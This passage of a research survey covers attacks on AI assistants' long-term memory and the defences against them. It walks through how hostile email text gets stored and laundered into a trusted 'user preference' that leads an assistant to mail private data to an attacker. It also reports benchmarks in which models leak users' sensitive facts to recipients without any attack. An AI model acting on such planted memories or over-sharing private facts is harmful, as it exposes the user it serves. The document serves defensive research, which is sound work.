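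The program did not follow rule 1, so its behavior does not disprove the theorem. But the original results of zero now look less reliable, because the researchers used the benchmark's supplied code, which may have had the fault all along. The fault might also explain how the assistant sent replies that the policy should have blocked.

The second defence, storing nothing after reading mail, also did poorly in some of these runs. With GLM-5 and a conversation history, it cut attack success only from 25% to 20%, a difference of one case.

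The labelling policy's downside varied much less than the attack rates. The policy's harmonic mean was zero for all seven models and every memory design.

### Which leaks the benchmark counts

In Trojan Hippo Bench, an attack succeeds if the attacker receives what the user has just said in the sensitive conversation, even if nothing from earlier sessions leaks. If Maya asked about her tax return, the test would check whether her income reached the attacker's mailbox, but not whether the diagnosis she mentioned months before did.

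The instruction in memory could ask for stored facts instead, and Tenable's attack on ChatGPT did extract some. How often this would work probably depends on the memory design. A saved list adds the diagnosis to the model's context in every conversation. With stored passages, a question about tax may not retrieve the diagnosis, so the attacker would do better to wait for a question about health.

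The difference matters most for the two defences that keep hostile text out of memory. They do nothing against an outside-address attack in a single session, where the diagnosis is already stored and the instruction is in an email the assistant has just opened. Their low rates in the benchmark are evidence only about planted instructions. The labelling policy would also stop the single-session attack, because it blocks the sending tools once the assistant reads the email.

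The benchmark doesn't detect the permitted-recipient attack. If a planted memory made the assistant add Maya's diagnosis to a message to her accountant, the benchmark would record no leak, since nothing reached the attacker's address. A test closer to her situation would store a private fact first, introduce the hostile text later, and count every recipient who learned the fact without needing it.

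## Whether a label survives when the assistant rewrites its own memory

Most defences that use labels or permissions depend on tracking where text came from. This is hard with an assistant's memory, because the assistant often stores a summary in its own words instead of the text it read. The software may then record the assistant, or even the user, as the author. This is called laundering, because the summary can still influence what the assistant does after the record of its untrusted source is lost.

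Researchers disagree about how to track a memory's origin. Some designs try to infer it later, from the memory's wording or from a record of what went into it. Others label the origin when the software stores the memory and never let a rewrite make that label more trusted. That rule is safer, but it can stop the assistant from acting on much of what it remembers.

### How a stranger's sentence becomes Maya's preference

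Suppose the email in the planted-memory attack gives an outside address for copies of tax documents. Maya's assistant reads it while answering the clinic. A separate model then extracts facts worth keeping and records that Maya has her tax documents copied to that address. The entry contains no command and looks harmless. When she asks for help with her tax return weeks later, the software retrieves it as one of her preferences. Any "untrusted" label on the email is missing from the entry unless the memory software copied it over.

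In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewritten memories misrepresent where hostile text came from. Six small open models wrote memories from tasks in which an agent had read hostile outside text. In cases based on AgentDojo, 95.8% to 100% of the memories presented that text as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. The prompt in the vulnerable set-up asked for helpful memories without tracking how trustworthy each source was, so a better prompt might lower the rate.

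Using a stronger model does not remove the problem. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested Mem0, a memory system in commercial use, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracting the facts. The attacker's message looked like an ordinary note, and in every run, all ten injections led Mem0 to store administrator clearance as a fact.

### Three ways to launder an origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that existing defences judge memories by features an attacker can change. The paper describes three ways to do this:

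- **Self-summary:** the agent paraphrases untrusted text into its own note, and the link to the source is lost.
- **Echo by a trusted tool:** a tool that the system trusts returns the attacker's content. For example, Maya's assistant might save the attacker's address as a contact and later get it back from her contacts.
- **Manufactured agreement:** the attacker plants the same claim several times, so a defence that counts supporting memories finds a consensus.

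Louck ranks trust levels as untrusted < agent < trusted. A defence D gives each memory x a level D(x). The defence is malleable if some sequence τ of these three changes can raise the level without real consent from the user or a trusted source:

D(τ(x)) > D(x).

A filter D is non-malleable if D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x) for every memory x and every sequence τ of rewrites by the assistant. A filter that rejects the attacker's email but accepts the assistant's paraphrase of it is malleable.

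### Fixing a memory's authority when it is written

Louck's design, TMA-NM, puts a monitor between the agent and its memory. The monitor is ordinary software that assigns each text an origin based on the channel it arrived on, regardless of any origin stated in the text. Memories from the user or a trusted tool can support actions such as payments and emails. The agent's own notes can only inform its answers, and outside text cannot authorise any action.

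A note derived from outside text gets the lowest level, however harmless it looks. The output of a trusted tool gets that level too if anything untrusted went into the call. This rule covers one call at a time. If the assistant saved the attacker's address as a contact and looked it up later, the lookup would have no untrusted inputs. The monitor would have to block the original save or make sure the contacts app kept the label.

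Before a consequential action, TMA-NM follows these steps:

1. Identify the value that matters for security, such as the payee or recipient.
2. Find any untrusted memories that push for this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted sources that support the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
4. If the user has just authorised this exact action, use up that authorisation and allow the action.
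5. Otherwise, refuse.

The authorisation is a single-use token that names the tool, the value and the amount. If an attacker changes the recipient after Maya approves a message, the token no longer matches.

In the tax conversation, the security-relevant value is the outside address. The planted memory influences the assistant to use it and no trusted source supports it, so TMA-NM blocks the message unless Maya approves. Waiting or having the assistant rewrite the memory again doesn't help the attacker.

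The permitted-recipient attack could still succeed. If a planted memory makes the assistant add Maya's diagnosis to a message to her accountant, step 2 allows the message because the accountant's address doesn't come from an untrusted memory.

### What the three theorems prove

Louck described the process of writing, retrieving and acting in TLA+, a formal language for specifying systems, and used a program to check every state the model could reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a threshold of two trusted sources. A state is forbidden if an untrusted memory has authorised a consequential action without enough trusted sources or the user's authorisation. The three theorems state that:

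1. A gate that decides from a memory's content, or from a derivation record that depends on content, is malleable and permits a forbidden state. The attacker gets untrusted text stored, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it.
2. Without fixing the origin at the time of writing, a forbidden state is reachable. Fixing it is therefore necessary within this model.
3. With the origin fixed and TMA-NM's rules for raising trust, none of the 3,270 reachable states is forbidden.

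The same program checked that single steps preserve a stronger condition, which supports extending the third result to larger memories. Louck makes part of that argument by hand and leaves a fully mechanised proof to later work.

In the formal model, paraphrasing changes a memory's text and derivation record but can't change its origin. A real system has to determine which texts influenced a new note. It can do this safely by treating every note as untrusted if anything untrusted was in the context when the note was written. More precise tracking could miss a value that the assistant pieced together from several fragments, a gap Louck acknowledges.

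The guarantee also depends on correct origin labels. Louck tested what happens when an attacker controls supposedly trusted sources. With a threshold of two, compromising one source was not enough for an attack to succeed, but 67% of attacks succeeded when two independent sources were compromised. Raising the threshold to three stopped those attacks.

For Maya, ordinary labelling mistakes may be the bigger risk. Her mail tool is authentic, but strangers wrote most of what it returns, so the vendor must not list it as a trusted source. If she pastes the clinic's email into the chat, the channel label will mark the text as hers.

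### Louck's benchmark, and how it represents CaMeL and FIDES

Louck compared five defence rules on eight models, including GPT-5's chat model, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The laundering column averages the three methods. The last two columns show how often each rule automatically allowed legitimate actions, first with support from trusted sources and then without it.

| Defence | Direct attack success | Laundering success | Supported actions allowed | Unsupported actions allowed |
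|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Score the content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow derivation records | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Single-session capability and flow control | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The fourth row stands for systems like CaMeL and FIDES, but Louck did not run either one. The benchmark instead uses a simple rule that treats memory as clean and approves any value retrieved from it, so the row matches the one for no defence.

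The rule reasonably represents an assistant that puts memories in the planner's starting text, which CaMeL trusts and FIDES trusts by default. It doesn't represent one that fetches memories as labelled values. The 84% and 68% figures show what happens when a system trusts a poisoned memory, but they aren't measured failure rates for CaMeL or FIDES.

No attack succeeded against TMA-NM in 192 attempts of each type. This result also follows largely from the set-up, because the benchmark supplied the correct origins, but it confirms that the program applies its rule. A test with Mem0 is more informative because Mem0 rewrites what it stores, while TMA-NM keeps the origins in its own records. In 96 trials, TMA-NM reduced attack success from 50% to zero. It allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same number as the undefended agent.

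Louck also tried to detect laundered memories by having a model score their content. When the scorer allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of attacks succeeded. The best setting that kept attack success below 5% allowed only a third of the legitimate actions.

### Recording what each memory came from

In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) try to preserve a record of each memory's origin. The writer signs each entry, and the software links it to the earlier entries it came from. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the older entry influenced the new one. The new entry takes the lowest trust level among the sources whose link weight exceeds a threshold τ. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists along any chain in which every link's weight exceeds τ.

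Signatures alone do not prevent laundering, because the assistant's signature on a laundered summary is genuine. In scripted tests without a live model, signatures alone stopped one of three attacks, and the full MemLineage design stopped all three. In live tests with GPT-5.3 Codex, the agent made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

The weights are a weakness if a model estimates them. Suppose it gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and multiplies the weight by 0.7 at each further rewriting. The fifth link then has a weight of

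0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22.

With a threshold of 0.3, this link no longer counts. MemLineage trusts an entry by default if none of its links are above the threshold, so five rewrites can remove the label. An attacker can also dilute the malicious source by adding harmless ones, or exploit an entry that lists no sources. Stricter settings stopped these attacks in tests, but one setting also blocked a legitimate reminder the user had saved directly.

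Louck's simulated version of this approach assumes that a summary loses the link to its source, and 47% of laundering attacks succeeded against it. A stricter version that refused to act when the record was inconclusive stopped the self-summary attacks, but 74% of tool echoes still succeeded.

MemLineage's simplest mode, which Ouyang and Hou used for their main tests, gives full weight to everything the agent had retrieved when it wrote the entry. A summary therefore keeps its link to its sources as long as the software records the retrieval. This mode treats summaries much as TMA-NM does, and it also tends to distrust too much.

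### Inferring influence from meaning

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which checks whether a source influenced an agent's action after the agent has acted. It is designed to save source labels with memories and restore them in later sessions. It first looks for exact markers, shared wording and similar meaning. If it finds none, another model judges whether the agent would still have acted if neutral text had replaced the source. This can reveal that an email influenced a decision even if none of its words appear in the agent's message.

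Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, untrusted content reached or influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.928. A FIDES-based baseline scored 0.522.

That comparison favours NeuroTaint because the baseline treats any path from a source to an action as evidence that content flowed along it. FIDES was designed to prevent unsafe flows even if that means blocking harmless ones, and the benchmark counts those unnecessary blocks as false alarms. The baseline also loses its labels between sessions.

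NeuroTaint performed worst in the conditions that matter most for Maya. With the Mem0 framework, it found only seven of ten cases, its lowest rate for any framework. Ten of its 13 total misses involved content that had become hard to recognise after paraphrasing or delayed retrieval. Ouyang and Hou also object that its labels have no cryptographic protection, so anyone who can write to the memory store could change them. NeuroTaint could help Maya find and delete a planted memory, but it could not get back a diagnosis the assistant had already sent.

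### Summaries within one long conversation

Laundering can also happen without persistent memory. When a conversation nears the model's context limit, the software replaces earlier turns with a summary, a step called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that every long session needs this step. Memory software can reject a suspicious item, but a compaction summary has to cover the whole conversation, and the record of where each piece of information came from is lost when the model condenses it.

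Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied how compaction affects defences such as Progent, which derive permissions from the user's request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted the summary as a user message. Progent takes the latest user message as the request, so it can treat the summary as the user's own words.

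In one test, a user gave their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, written by an attacker, listed a different account as plain data. After compaction replaced the earlier messages with a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies generated from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the policy and 59% with another. Policies based on the user's own messages never allowed this.

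Progent's own integrations write one policy per session, but for this test Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request. They made this change because, in separate two-task sessions, the agent finished the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 with a new one.

More careful summaries solve only part of the problem. Newer models marked injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely marked an account number presented as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that judges only the text. Let p_L be the chance that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

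p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right side, the total variation distance, measures how much texts containing legitimate records differ from texts containing forged ones. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they are completely distinguishable. If an attacker imitates a real notice perfectly, the distance is 0 and the system must accept legitimate and forged records equally often. This supports Louck's claim that a system cannot establish a memory's authority by reading its text.

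Fei and colleagues' solution gives the agent the summary but gives Progent only the user's exact messages. Software authenticates each message on arrival and checks that the list is complete and in order. If a check fails, Progent permits no tool calls. Louck's origin labels would not be enough, because an attacker could replay a genuine request that Maya had since cancelled.

| What Progent reads | Where the agent gets the summary | Attacks completed in 40 runs | User tasks completed |
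|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | User message | 7 | 9 |
| The latest message only | Tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Authenticated user messages | User message | 0 | 13 |
| Authenticated user messages | Tool result | 0 | 19 |

Simply moving the summary out of the user's messages did almost as well in this test. But Progent then no longer had the user's earlier request, and in the rent example its policy never restricted the recipient.

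Fei and colleagues also ran CaMeL itself after compaction, and 3 of 36 attacks succeeded. This is direct evidence that a poisoned summary can get past CaMeL, but the test covers one conversation and provides little evidence about memories saved for later ones. Their solution protects only values the user stated. If Maya asks her assistant to use whatever address is in the clinic's email, the software still has to establish who wrote that email.

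### How taint spreads through memory

Under the safe rule, anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, including many true memories. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) stresses that an origin label records where a memory came from, not whether it is accurate. The clinic's correct opening hours would be untrusted if the assistant learned them from an email.

The taint also spreads. Suppose an assistant retrieves ten facts with each message and 5% of its stored facts are untrusted. If it chose them at random, the chance of retrieving at least one untrusted fact would be

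1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A cautious system would then mark any new memory as untrusted, so the share of untrusted memories would rise. Once it reached 20%, about 89% of messages would trigger retrieval of at least one untrusted fact. Real retrieval depends on the topic, so memories about Maya's medical appointments would become untrusted sooner than those about subjects she never discusses by email.

Labeling each memory separately, as *AgentKernel* does, would slow this spread. *AgentKernel* also adds a list of permitted operations that the operating system enforces regardless of labels, in case a label is wrong.

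A system can also check each value in a tool call separately, instead of blocking the whole action whenever the context contains something untrusted. Ouyang and Hou tested both approaches on 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted information. Blocking by context allowed none of them, while checking each value allowed nine and still rejected every value the attacker supplied. In some cases, the software replaced the attacker's value with one from a trusted source, such as the account number on a verified bill.

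### Ways to make a memory trusted again

TMA-NM can treat a value as trusted once two independent sources support it. When Louck removed this option, task success fell from 96% to 77%. A bank's internal register and a payment service might both confirm an account number, but Maya is unlikely to have two independent records of her sister's email address. Louck does not establish how often such sources exist in practice. Without them, TMA-NM prompts the user.

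In Louck's design, each confirmation covers a single action. PerMIT, the design by Jiang and colleagues, lets the user approve an exact value for a particular tool, and the assistant can then reuse that value with that tool without asking again. This would suit an address Maya uses often, but the approval does not limit the purpose or the other details of the call. When the assistant summarizes untrusted memories, PerMIT saves the summary as untrusted too.

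Xu and colleagues require more trust for riskier actions. Their design can use an outside memory to look something up, but it needs a recorded user confirmation before it sends data or spends money. Each confirmation applies to a particular user, target, type of risk and scope, and the scope can include an expiry date or a spending limit. The design does not accept text in memory as proof that the user has confirmed something.

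Garby and colleagues add a stricter condition in their formal language for agents. Endorsing a value doesn't make it trusted if untrusted text caused the program to reach the endorsement step. An attacker therefore can't clear the label on an email by writing text in it that prompts the assistant to run that step. TMA-NM is more permissive, because the user's authorisation counts even when an untrusted memory suggested the action.

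An assistant would need fewer confirmations if it saved Maya's own statements separately, in her exact words. If she typed her sister's address, the entry's only source would be Maya, so the software would have no reason to distrust it even if she had also opened the clinic's email in that conversation. This would not help with facts that Maya never typed, such as an appointment date the assistant read in an email.

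## Who may see a memory, and who approves its release

Software can enforce a rule that only Maya and her clinic may learn her diagnosis, but someone has to choose the rule. CaMeL and FIDES need a list of permitted readers for each value, and DelegateGuard needs a grant that names kinds of data and destinations. The right rule depends on the occasion. Maya may want a specialist at the clinic to know her diagnosis before an examination, but a shop that delivers to her home doesn't need it. The clinic's billing desk probably doesn't need it either when it asks for her new address.

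In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a disclosure violates someone's privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting, so the same fact can be proper to share with one recipient but not another. The assistant's designer could let the model, a fixed rule or Maya decide whether to share a fact.

### What models share when nobody attacks them

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models' judgement on ten invented people. Each person had about 147 stored facts, on subjects such as health, money, housing and legal trouble, and about 46 tasks. In each task, the model saw all of the person's facts and wrote a message for a stated purpose, such as applying to a bank's loan officer for a loan. On average, a task called for about seven of the facts, and about 84 were clearly improper to share.

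GPT-5 labelled whether each fact was appropriate for each task, because asking people about every pair would have taken too long. It answered from the viewpoints of someone who guards their privacy closely, someone who weighs risks and benefits, and someone unconcerned about privacy. The researchers scored only the pairs on which all the answers agreed.

Each model then wrote five messages per task. In the middle column below, a fact counts as leaked if it appeared at least once in a message that should have left it out.

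| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Leaks build up over many messages. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts at each task, the figure rose to 25.1%, or up to 37 facts per person. The model leaked different facts when it repeated the same task, so a user who checks a few messages learns little about what the next one will leak.

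GPT-5 often picked the right subject but not the right details. In messages to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and leaked 14.3% of those it didn't need. In other messages, it even told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence and an emergency room about a withheld bonus. Stricter prompts reduced leaks but also made GPT-5 leave out more of what the recipient needed.

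These tests involved no attacker, so an assistant can evidently share information improperly with a permitted recipient even without injected text. An attacker only has to make this more likely.

Newer models also leak. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used 599 people's judgements about leaks to guide the scoring of a new test. GPT-5.5 leaked something sensitive in 23.3% of the test's 200 scenarios, or 14.5% when the prompt stressed privacy. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same prompt cut leaks from 34.1% to 22.8% but raised the share of messages missing something necessary from 10.8% to 16.5%. The test includes only scenarios in which other models had leaked, so leak rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

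People don't always agree on what counts as a leak either. Two annotators gave the same verdict on a message 78% of the time, so a model that satisfied most people could still share something Maya wouldn't want shared.

### Memories that carry an audience

A fixed rule can avoid this judgement. In the design by Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, the software attaches to each memory a list of the people who were present when it was recorded. This list is the memory's audience, A, and always includes the assistant's owner. The people who can see the current conversation are its viewers, V. A memory may enter the model's context only if

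V ⊆ A,

which means that every current viewer belongs to the memory's audience.

Suppose Maya's assistant also takes part in group chats. When she talks to her sister alone, it can recall something from a chat with her sister and brother, but it can't bring up in that group chat what she and her sister said in private. If the software can't determine who is present, it lets the assistant use only public memories.

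When the software combines memories, it either keeps a separate result for each audience or limits the result to people who belong to every audience. The owner can widen access with a grant, which adds one audience to one memory. The grant does not extend to summaries of that memory.

Liu tested two implementations of the rule on 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. None of the 200,000 contexts that the implementations assembled contained a forbidden memory. Ordinary retrieval, which selects memories only by relevance, put at least one forbidden memory into 82% of its 100,000 contexts. Because the rule excludes forbidden memories by definition, the zero mainly confirms that the code applies the rule correctly.

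The recall results are more informative, because a strict rule could have made the assistant miss relevant memories. With the rule, 97% of the relevant memories that viewers were allowed to see appeared in the top five results, compared with 67% without it. Facts about other people no longer took up places in the results.

The guarantee depends on the software identifying people correctly. If it mistakes a stranger's address for the clinic's, it will apply the rule to the wrong person. The rule also does little for Maya when she talks to her assistant alone, because she is the only viewer and belongs to every audience, so every memory can enter the context. Liu (2026) had already noted in *Authorization Before Context* that planted text can reach the owner this way. Both papers leave prompt injection and control over the assistant's actions outside their scope.

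### Counting the recipient as a viewer

The clinic will read the assistant's reply, so the software could count the clinic as a viewer. Liu's rule would do this if the assistant joined the email thread as a participant, but not if Maya gave the instruction in a private chat and the assistant sent the email through a tool. The extension below would close this gap, but it is not in either paper, and the published proofs do not cover it.

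Let R be everyone who can read the outgoing message. The software determines R, starts a fresh context for writing the message, and admits a memory only if

{Maya} ∪ R ⊆ A.

It checks the recipients again when the message goes out, in case the model has changed them.

In the permitted-recipient attack, R is the clinic. Maya told the assistant her diagnosis in private, so the audience for that memory is {Maya}. The clinic is not in that audience, so the software keeps the diagnosis out of the context where the model reads the injected text. The model can't add a fact it has not seen, but it can still write "Thursday is fine". If the software let the diagnosis in and checked only the finished message, it would have to block this harmless reply too, because it can't tell which memories the model used.

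The outside-address attack fails because the attacker isn't in the audience allowed to see the diagnosis. If the software can't identify who will see a web request, it allows only public memories. This rule would also protect searches and image addresses if the software checks those channels. A memory planted through the attacker's email has the audience {Maya, attacker}, so it can't enter the context for a message to Maya's accountant.

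The difficult step is passing the task from the private chat to the new context. Maya's instruction is also private to her, but the model writing to the clinic needs it. If the model in the private chat summarized the task, injected text could cause it to include the diagnosis. The software would instead have to pass on Maya's exact words and treat them as a grant to the clinic.

The rule also blocks some proper disclosures. Maya mentioned her medicines in private, so if the clinic asks what she takes, she has to grant it access to that memory. If the memory software has merged the medicines with the diagnosis, the grant releases both. Keeping a separate result for each audience doesn't help, since the two facts have the same audience.

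Like CaMeL's reader rule, this one does not depend on the purpose of a message. If the diagnosis first arrived in an email from the clinic, the clinic is part of its audience, and injected text could get the diagnosis into a reply about an appointment. To keep the diagnosis from the front desk, R would have to list everyone with access to the clinic's mailbox, and Maya's software cannot determine who they are.

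### PerMIT: approving an exact value

Maya could handle the exceptions by approving them. PerMIT, the design by Jiang and colleagues, makes approval part of the memory system, though its purpose is to keep untrusted text from steering the assistant. Only what the user typed or someone has approved counts as trusted. Tool output, web pages and text the user pasted go into memory as untrusted.

The main model receives untrusted memories only as opaque handles, which are names that reveal nothing about the content. A second model, which has no tools, can search the hidden text. It returns another handle even if it finds nothing, so the result gives the main model no information. When the main model passes a handle to a tool, the software pauses the call and shows the approver the exact text, its source and the user's task. If the approver accepts, the tool runs with exactly that text.

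Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to email a dentist's phone number to their sister. In an earlier session, the assistant had fetched a web page about the dentist that also contained a planted instruction to send files to an attacker. The user typed the sister's address, so it needs no approval. The message body is a handle, so the software shows the user what it contains. The user accepts if the search found the phone number, but if it found the planted instruction, the user can see that the text is wrong and refuse.

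The researchers proved two theorems about a single user's assistant and checked their core in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The first, Action Integrity, requires each value passed to a sensitive tool to exactly match either something the user typed or something the user approved for that tool.

The other theorem, Reasoning Integrity, covers the main model's choices. Consider two runs that start in the same state, with the same typed inputs and the same random choices, but with different untrusted content. Let D be everything the software displayed to the user, including the approval decisions, and let B be everything the main model did. Then

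D(run 1) = D(run 2) ⇒ B(run 1) = B(run 2).

A hidden instruction therefore can't change the assistant's behaviour without also changing something the user could see. Both theorems hold regardless of how the model behaves, as long as the software labels sources correctly, never alters stored text, and displays it faithfully. They do not guarantee that the approver will make good decisions.

### Results with careless, ideal and automated approval

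Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo Bench with different approvers. Each cell shows the average score over the benchmark's seven kinds of harmless task, followed by the attack success rate.

| Approver | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 97% / 0% | 93% / 10% | 91% / 10% | 89% / 0% |
| Always decides correctly | 97% / 0% | 93% / 0% | 91% / 0% | 89% / 0% |
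| The assistant's own model | 93% / 0% | 88% / 0% | 91% / 0% | 83% / 0% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 87% / 0% | 83% / 0% | 78% / 0% | 79% / 0% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 83% / 0% | 84% / 0% | 71% / 0% | 84% / 0% |

PerMIT keeps the assistant much more useful than the policy of labelling memory and blocking mail. PerMIT's harmonic mean was between 86% and 96% with the ideal approver, compared with zero for the other policy.

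The zeros are weak evidence of how well the models approve requests. When the approver accepted everything, no attacks succeeded with Sonnet or GPT-5.4, and 10% succeeded with each of GLM-5 and Kimi. If the test had the benchmark's usual 20 cases, that is two attacks per model, so the automated approvers may have had only about four successful attacks to prevent. Jiang and colleagues point out that the second model sometimes returned clean text or refused the attack, and in those cases the approver never saw anything harmful. They did not search for text that would deceive the approvers.

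Automated approval made the assistant less useful because the approvers rejected some harmless requests. The assistant's own model, used as the approver, rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests. The small Qwen models rejected 8% to 32%, depending on the assistant. The worst combination was Kimi as the assistant with Qwen-3.5-4B as the approver, which lowered the harmonic mean to 50%.

### What an approval does not cover

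An approval in PerMIT leaves open the purpose and the other arguments of a call, and it also has no time limit. Suppose a newsletter asks for a reply, and Maya approves its address for the mail tool. The address stays approved, so the assistant could later send it a different message without asking about the recipient again. An attacker could also split a plan into pieces that each look harmless. Jiang and colleagues leave tests of such delayed combinations to later work.

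The theorems restrict the influence of untrusted text but not where the user's own facts may go. Maya typed her diagnosis, so PerMIT treats it as trusted. Action Integrity allows the assistant to send a value she typed to any recipient whose address she typed or approved. If the model shares more than the clinic needs to know, as models did in *CIMemories*, neither theorem prevents the disclosure.

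PerMIT would still stop many permitted-recipient attacks. If Maya types "tell the clinic Thursday is fine", the assistant can reply without reading the clinic's email, and the main model gets only a handle in place of the injected text. If she types "answer the clinic's question", the assistant needs to read the question, so the software asks her to approve showing the text to the main model. If she approves the whole email without noticing the injected sentence, the main model has both the instruction and the diagnosis.

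Maya gets another chance to catch the leak if the assistant writes the reply itself and the developer treats the email body as a sensitive argument. The software then shows her the draft, because she neither typed nor approved that exact text, and she has to notice one extra phrase in an otherwise correct message.

### Whether people read the prompts

Most of the recent evidence comes from software developers, whose coding agents ask permission to run commands or change files. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

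Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the requests may deserve approval.

Developers who review their agents' code carefully may still approve the agents' actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the danger may not be enough.

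An experiment gives more direct evidence, because the researchers knew which requests were wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what the user had authorised. When the software asked about each action, participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. If Maya approved an attacker's requests at that rate, the attacker would need two or three attempts on average to get one through.

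These people were supervising a simulation and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own medical records. But they faced only one day of prompts, too little time to develop much of the habit that the surveyed developers describe. Maya would see prompts often. When Sonnet approved its own requests in PerMIT's tests, it made 107 requests in 120 harmless checks, or nearly one per check. Those checks concentrate on memory and mail, so ordinary use might produce fewer.

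### Fewer, clearer or automated approvals

Letting users write rules in advance, as a way to reduce prompts, worked badly in the same experiment. Among the first 94 participants analysed, self-written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking about each action. Participants with rules also approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts, though this figure isn't a fair comparison between the methods because it includes only actions their rules had left open.

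PerMIT reduces prompts by reusing approvals, including other people's. Once enough users have approved a shared entry, later users can rely on it without approving it themselves. In a simulation of 120 users, this reduced the number of approvals each user had to give by 38%. Sharing approvals suits general knowledge, such as how to fix a phone's settings, but strangers cannot confirm the address of Maya's sister or decide who should know her diagnosis.

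Audience labels could help more with personal facts. The software would ask Maya only when a message needed a memory whose audience did not include the recipient. It would not ask before sending "Thursday is fine", but it would before sending her list of medicines. People might also pay more attention to rare prompts, since 63.6% of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they look more closely at unexpected requests.

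The prompt could also be clearer. If it shows a full draft, Maya has to search for the problem. A prompt based on audience labels could instead state the fact and the new recipient, for example "The clinic's front desk will learn your diagnosis". Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended, and make clear whether an action can be undone. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also wanted agents whose actions they could limit, observe and reverse. Maya can't undo an email once someone has read it, but a delay before sending would give her time to cancel it.

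Automated approvers don't get tired, but they have to judge what counts as a leak, which is difficult for models. Tamber and colleagues asked four leading models to identify leaks and compared their answers with the researchers' own careful labels. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.45, compared with 0.62 for the majority verdict of the human annotators. The models improved to 0.54 when they were shown how people had judged another reply to the same request. An automated approver also has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to manipulate it too.

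An automated approver is safer as an additional check than as a replacement for the user. If it can only refuse a request or pass it to Maya, text that deceives it leaves her with the same decision she would face without it. However, she might read less carefully because she expects it to catch mistakes. In the experiment, participants with an automated reviewer approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% for those without one, though a difference that small may be due to chance.
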